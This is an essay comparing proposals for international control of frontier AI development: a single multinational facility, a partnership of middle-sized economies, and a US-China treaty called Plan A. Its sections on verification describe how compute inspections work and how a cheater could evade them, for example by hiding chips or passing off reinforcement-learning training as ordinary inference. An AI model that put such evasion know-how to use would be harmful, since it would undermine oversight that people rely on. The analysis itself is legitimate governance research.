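MacAskill's and Belfield's plans leave the United States in charge of most decisions. Three other designs spread control more widely. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one multinational facility and a ban on frontier training everywhere else. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for middle-sized economies to pool their resources and build their own models. *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) proposes "Plan A", a treaty under which dozens of companies would continue developing AI at a pace that the United States and China agree on.

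| | World monopoly | Partnership of middle-sized economies | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may train frontier models | One multinational facility | The partnership and everyone else | Dozens of companies, below a common ceiling |
| Who pays | Member states | Members, in money, chips, data or staff | Mostly the companies |
| Who decides | Members, under rules nobody has written yet | Managers, with member governments overseeing them | Each government for its own companies; the US and China together for the ceiling |
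| How members detect cheating | Cloud companies watch for large runs, and members check on each other | The question hardly arises, because the design bans nothing | Auditors in data centres and chip factories |
| What happens to those who refuse | They lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Nothing | They get no new chips |

### One facility for the whole world

Only MAGIC would be allowed to train a model using more than a set amount of computation, for which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP. Almost all AI developers use cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs. These companies would refuse any training run above the limit, and member states would check one another's enforcement. Later, members would keep a directory of AI chips and stop selling chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

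The facility's researchers would start with models no more capable than existing ones and look for designs they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the models more capable; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as systems for medical research, which all members would share. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), adds a worldwide cap on computing so that the facility could do this work without racing anyone.

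The proposal sets out no budget or voting rules, and Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to it. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first banning large training runs at home, then turning those bans into a treaty.

The limit is so low that the ban would be very hard to enforce. A run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 930,000 H100-hours, which cost $1.9 million at $2 each. A thousand H100s could finish it in 39 days while drawing a little over a megawatt, far less than the gigawatt sites that satellites can easily spot. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as the limit allows. Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower the limit further as algorithms improve, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters.

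Keeping the facility's own work secret would also be difficult. The facility would have no internet connection, and its staff would face background checks, prison for leaks and a ban on similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the American military kept the Manhattan Project secret although 130,000 people worked on it. But Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. A facility that recruited from many countries would find it even harder to protect its secrets.

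Their more hopeful precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Manufacturers accepted it partly because they could sell other chemicals that did the same job. A company that gave up frontier AI would have only narrower or older models to sell.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 the US State Department published a similar proposal for atomic energy, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which it had commissioned from a small group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The group concluded that inspection alone would fail. If countries could run their own uranium plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for, and a government could switch to making bombs at any time.

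The report therefore proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could carry out safer activities, such as running small research reactors, under licence. An inspector who found an enrichment plant outside the authority's control would need no further evidence of cheating. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have plants of their own.

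Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, took a tougher version to the United Nations in June. It added punishments for violators that the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to reverse the order: countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

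The veto probably wasn't the decisive reason for the failure, though it is the best known. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors and abandon its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after giving them up, the Americans would have known how to make more. America's allies would also have had a majority in the authority. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

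A world AI monopoly would face the same quarrel over who stops first. It would also lack the 1946 plan's best feature, which was that inspectors would not have to establish what each site was doing. Data centres outside MAGIC would be legal, because people would still use them to run older and smaller models. But the same chips can also train new models, so inspectors would have to check how each data centre was being used. The consortium would have one advantage over the atomic authority: very few companies can make advanced chips, while many countries have uranium.

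### A partnership of middle-sized economies

The *Blueprint*, by 29 researchers, several of them at Oxford, would add a competitor to the American and Chinese developers rather than give anyone a monopoly. Abecassis and colleagues don't name its intended members but call them "AI bridge powers", meaning countries that have good researchers, data and computers but not enough of them to keep up with the frontier on their own. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India as partners for the European Union.

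Abecassis and colleagues argue that these countries must otherwise choose between relying on foreign models, which the supplier's government can cut off, and avoiding them, which would cause their economies and armies to fall behind. The US government's abrupt withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in 2026 makes a cutoff look more realistic than it did when they wrote.

They give no total budget or dated timetable, but they project that the cost of the leading training run would rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading cluster of chips from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These figures now look low. They are based on the cost of a run growing 2.4-fold a year, and at Epoch AI's newer rate of 3.5-fold the 2028 run would cost about $21 billion. Final runs also made up only 10 to 23 per cent of research computing at the three developers that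 Denain and Wu studied. At those proportions, even a $6.6 billion run implies a research computing budget of $29 billion to $66 billion.

European governments have put some money into shared computers, but not into a joint frontier model. Abecassis and colleagues count more than €20 billion in EU commitments. By November 2025, the Jupiter supercomputer in Germany was running with 24,000 AI chips, and a large French machine, Alice Recoque, was due in 2026. Five "gigafactories", with more than 100,000 chips each, were to follow by 2027. In *EU needs a CERN moment*, Pataki and Reddel estimate that a European "CERN for AI" would cost €30 billion to €35 billion, roughly what Anthropic alone now spends on computing in a year.

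The five gigafactories could support a serious project if their owners used them together. If each has 100,000 chips as fast as an H100, a 100-day run at 30 per cent of peak speed would reach about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP, probably close to the largest runs of 2026. But if the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the partnership would be between ten months and two years behind by the end of 2027, depending on how large those runs are now. Chips twice as fast would shorten the lag by five months. The partnership would also need to connect sites in different countries and turn away other researchers and companies that want to use them.

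So the partnership might spend tens of billions and end up no closer to the frontier than the open-weight models anyone can download. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to stop the release of open models once they become dangerous enough. They also worry about licence restrictions, such as Meta's ban on most military uses. The project therefore makes most sense as insurance against the end of open releases. They think it could also concentrate on reliability, which hospitals and governments may value more than a few extra months of progress. They hope better algorithms will partly make up for its shortage of chips.

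Finding researchers may be easier than finding chips. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this count includes people who left home long ago for jobs in California, so it is weak evidence of how many would return.

The partnership would also depend on American goodwill. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that "computing power" in practice means American-designed chips, and that their plan assumes continued access to them. The US government could restrict sales to a competitor, but if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined, they would have the same leverage over chipmaking as in MacAskill's plan.

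### CERN and Airbus as precedents

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that governments can share equipment none of them would buy alone. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and members pay according to their national income. The think tank Chatham House says that CERN's legal status and direct government funding make it less vulnerable to political pressure than a national laboratory.

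But CERN publishes its results and does no military work, while a frontier AI project would have to guard its methods and would interest every member's defence ministry. CERN can also take its time, because a collider without a competitor loses little by arriving late. Its members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and it started up in 2008, whereas frontier models go out of date within months.

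Airbus is a better precedent because it entered a market that American companies already led. France and West Germany launched it in 1969, and governments lent it development money that it repaid from sales. Its first aircraft, the A300, used American engines, so a joint project can survive while depending on a foreign supplier. But Airbus did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. It survived those decades because an airliner design sells for many years. An AI partnership whose first model was two years late would have almost nothing to sell, and its members would have to keep paying until a later model caught up.

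Abecassis and colleagues accept that these precedents would need major changes to work at the pace of AI development. The parts worth copying are the scale of contributions to CERN and Airbus's willingness to build a commercial product. Neither is evidence that a group of governments can pay for, build and replace a product every few months.

### Plan A

Plan A slows everyone down instead of helping one developer win. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, presents it as a recommendation, and doesn't expect governments to follow it. The scenario goes roughly as follows:

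1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop racing towards superintelligence. Each declares where its AI chips are.
2. Companies pause new training runs while the two governments negotiate, according to a reader's *Executive summary*. They can still run existing models.
3. Training resumes in the early 2030s. Frontier companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Both governments raise a ceiling on capability at the same time and by the same amount.
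4. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts, and put huge numbers of these AIs to work on making more advanced AI safe.
5. Around 2040, if that work succeeds, they allow superintelligence.

In the scenario, governments also give trustworthy AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people keep control of ordinary policy. The blog post *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote parts of the plan, defends this step as protection against coups and broken treaties. Many people who like the first four steps will reject this one, but the first four don't depend on it.

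The AI Futures Project argues against a single project because it would concentrate power. Even if the company or government that won the race kept its AI under control, a tiny group, or one person, would command "the world's only army of superintelligences" for some months. The AI Futures Project also doesn't expect the winner to have much of a lead or to use it to slow down. Publishing research is meant to remove the reward for racing, since a company that has to reveal a discovery can't use it to pull ahead. Outside scientists can also look for dangers that the developer missed, a benefit that *Total research transparency would be nice* emphasises.

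Openness can also help people who are breaking the rules. A hidden project could copy every published improvement, and a sufficiently efficient algorithm might make small clusters dangerous. Plan A tries to limit this risk by having companies improve their models mainly through larger training runs, which inspectors can count. That might fail if researchers accidentally find a much better method.

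A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out that none of its scenarios has the American government taking over the AI companies, despite strong political reasons to do so. The reader was wrong to think the Defense Production Act still allows this, but the general objection is fair, because a president frightened enough to negotiate with China might well want control of the companies first.

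### Checking a limit on training

Any limit on training needs a way to find the chips and learn what they are being used for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says inspectors would start with computing power because they can measure it and only a few companies have a great deal of it. *Introducing Plan A* says investigators could trace about 98.5 per cent of existing chips from their power use and from the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. They would move these chips to licensed data centres, and auditors in chip factories would make sure new chips went there too.

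Suppose an agreement allows a data centre to answer customers' questions with an existing model but not to train a new one. Equipment on the network records what the chips send out. An inspector picks answers at random, runs the declared model on a trusted computer and checks that the results match. If a fraction f of the answers is false, the chance that n checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1 per cent false answers, 300 checks would detect the cheating 95 per cent of the time.

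The inspector must also rule out training that sends out no answers. Training across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than answering questions does, so it would help to limit the traffic between chips, meter their power and regularly wipe their memory. This equipment isn't ready. An early test took about 24 hours to wipe one rack of chips and apparently left more than 100 terabytes of memory untouched. In *AI Verification is needed*, Amodo, a company building such tools, asks governments and developers to decide which claims they most need to check.

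Reinforcement learning also makes inspection harder because the model spends most of its training time writing answers, which looks like ordinary use. A cheat could generate the answers in a monitored data centre, pretend they were for customers, and use hidden chips only to adjust the weights. Inspectors would need to know where the answers went as well as which model wrote them.

David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if governments agreed to a pause today, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty to prevent superintelligence would similarly require either permanent on-site monitoring or switched-off chips until remote monitoring matures. Better monitoring equipment would make an agreement much cheaper, because shutting down data centres would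 cut off paying customers. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, considers some agreements workable but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI inside weapons, which no army wants a rival to examine.

The remaining 1.5 per cent of chips matters more under some rules than others. China has the equivalent of about three million H100s, so it could hide 45,000. In a year, at 30 per cent of peak speed, they could perform about 4×10²⁶ operations, enough for one training run the size of Grok 3's or 400 runs at MAGIC's limit. Under Plan A, a project of this size would be far behind the legal ones while the ceiling was rising, but it could start to catch up during the long pause in the 2030s.

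*Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan doesn't delay superintelligence indefinitely. But the stock of chips is growing quickly. If China's grew 2.5-fold a year until late 2029, 1.5 per cent of it would equal about 700,000 H100s, nearly half of Colossus 2. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the plan's writers disagreed about covert projects and are still very uncertain.

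### Deterring either side from leaving

Finding a violation is useful only if the other side can respond. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". Each government would hold switches that could disable the data centres its rival built after the agreement. The two might also build where the rival could destroy the data centres without starting a world war. America could build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada, though both host countries would have to agree to house data centres that might be attacked. A government that left the treaty would then lose the computing power it had gained under it.

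The threat is easier to believe than a promise to go to war, but it doesn't affect the two countries equally. If the treaty collapsed and both sides lost their new data centres, they would be left with their old ones. America currently has five times as much computing power as China, so China would have more reason to preserve the treaty. As in MacAskill's plan, a government might also use its switches by mistake or in an unrelated quarrel.

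The inspection equipment would be cheap by comparison. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the plan, puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars. The equipment might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre, or $38 million to $380 million for a typical gigawatt site.

Plan A is much less clear about how the two governments would settle disagreements. Each would regulate its own companies, and other countries that joined would get some benefits but little say in decisions. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, doubts that other democracies could have much influence, because China would object to any arrangement in which they could outvote it. If the US thought a new model was safe and China didn't, the plan would presumably leave the ceiling where it was. That would protect both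 sides from a reckless decision, but a long deadlock would give each a reason to leave.

### Where each design is most likely to fail

Plan A depends most on verification. It leaves companies, staff and nearly all the world's AI chips in two rival countries, either of which could start racing again at short notice, so there is no deal unless each can see what the other is doing. It also needs American consent, but it lets American companies stay in business and gives the US government a way to slow China as well as itself.

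The world monopoly needs inspection at least as much, but it would probably fail earlier because the United States would not consent. The United States has the leading companies and about three-quarters of frontier computing, and MAGIC would shut down most of that work. China would also have to agree, though it would be giving up second place.

Money is the main obstacle to the partnership of middle-sized economies. Its members can start without a treaty or permission from the United States or China, provided they can still buy chips. But they would have to spend at roughly the leaders' rate for years, and several parliaments would have to approve that spending while cheaper foreign models were available.

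### Proposals from the laboratories and Britain

AI companies took some voluntary steps to slow down in late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI act as people intend), though smaller experiments would continue. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company can evidently do little alone to postpone them, especially if it continues its other research.

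The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Laboratories would raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, which is close to Plan A's moving ceiling. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight, and a better model scores lower.

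Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to manipulate and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last point is serious because inspectors would find reinforcement learning the hardest kind of training to recognise.

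Britain also wants governments to act. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Andy Burnham would use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. This is much less than Plan A would require, but the G20 includes the United States and China, the two countries whose governments would have to agree on a ceiling. Because the group works by consensus, either could keep a limit on training out of the text.
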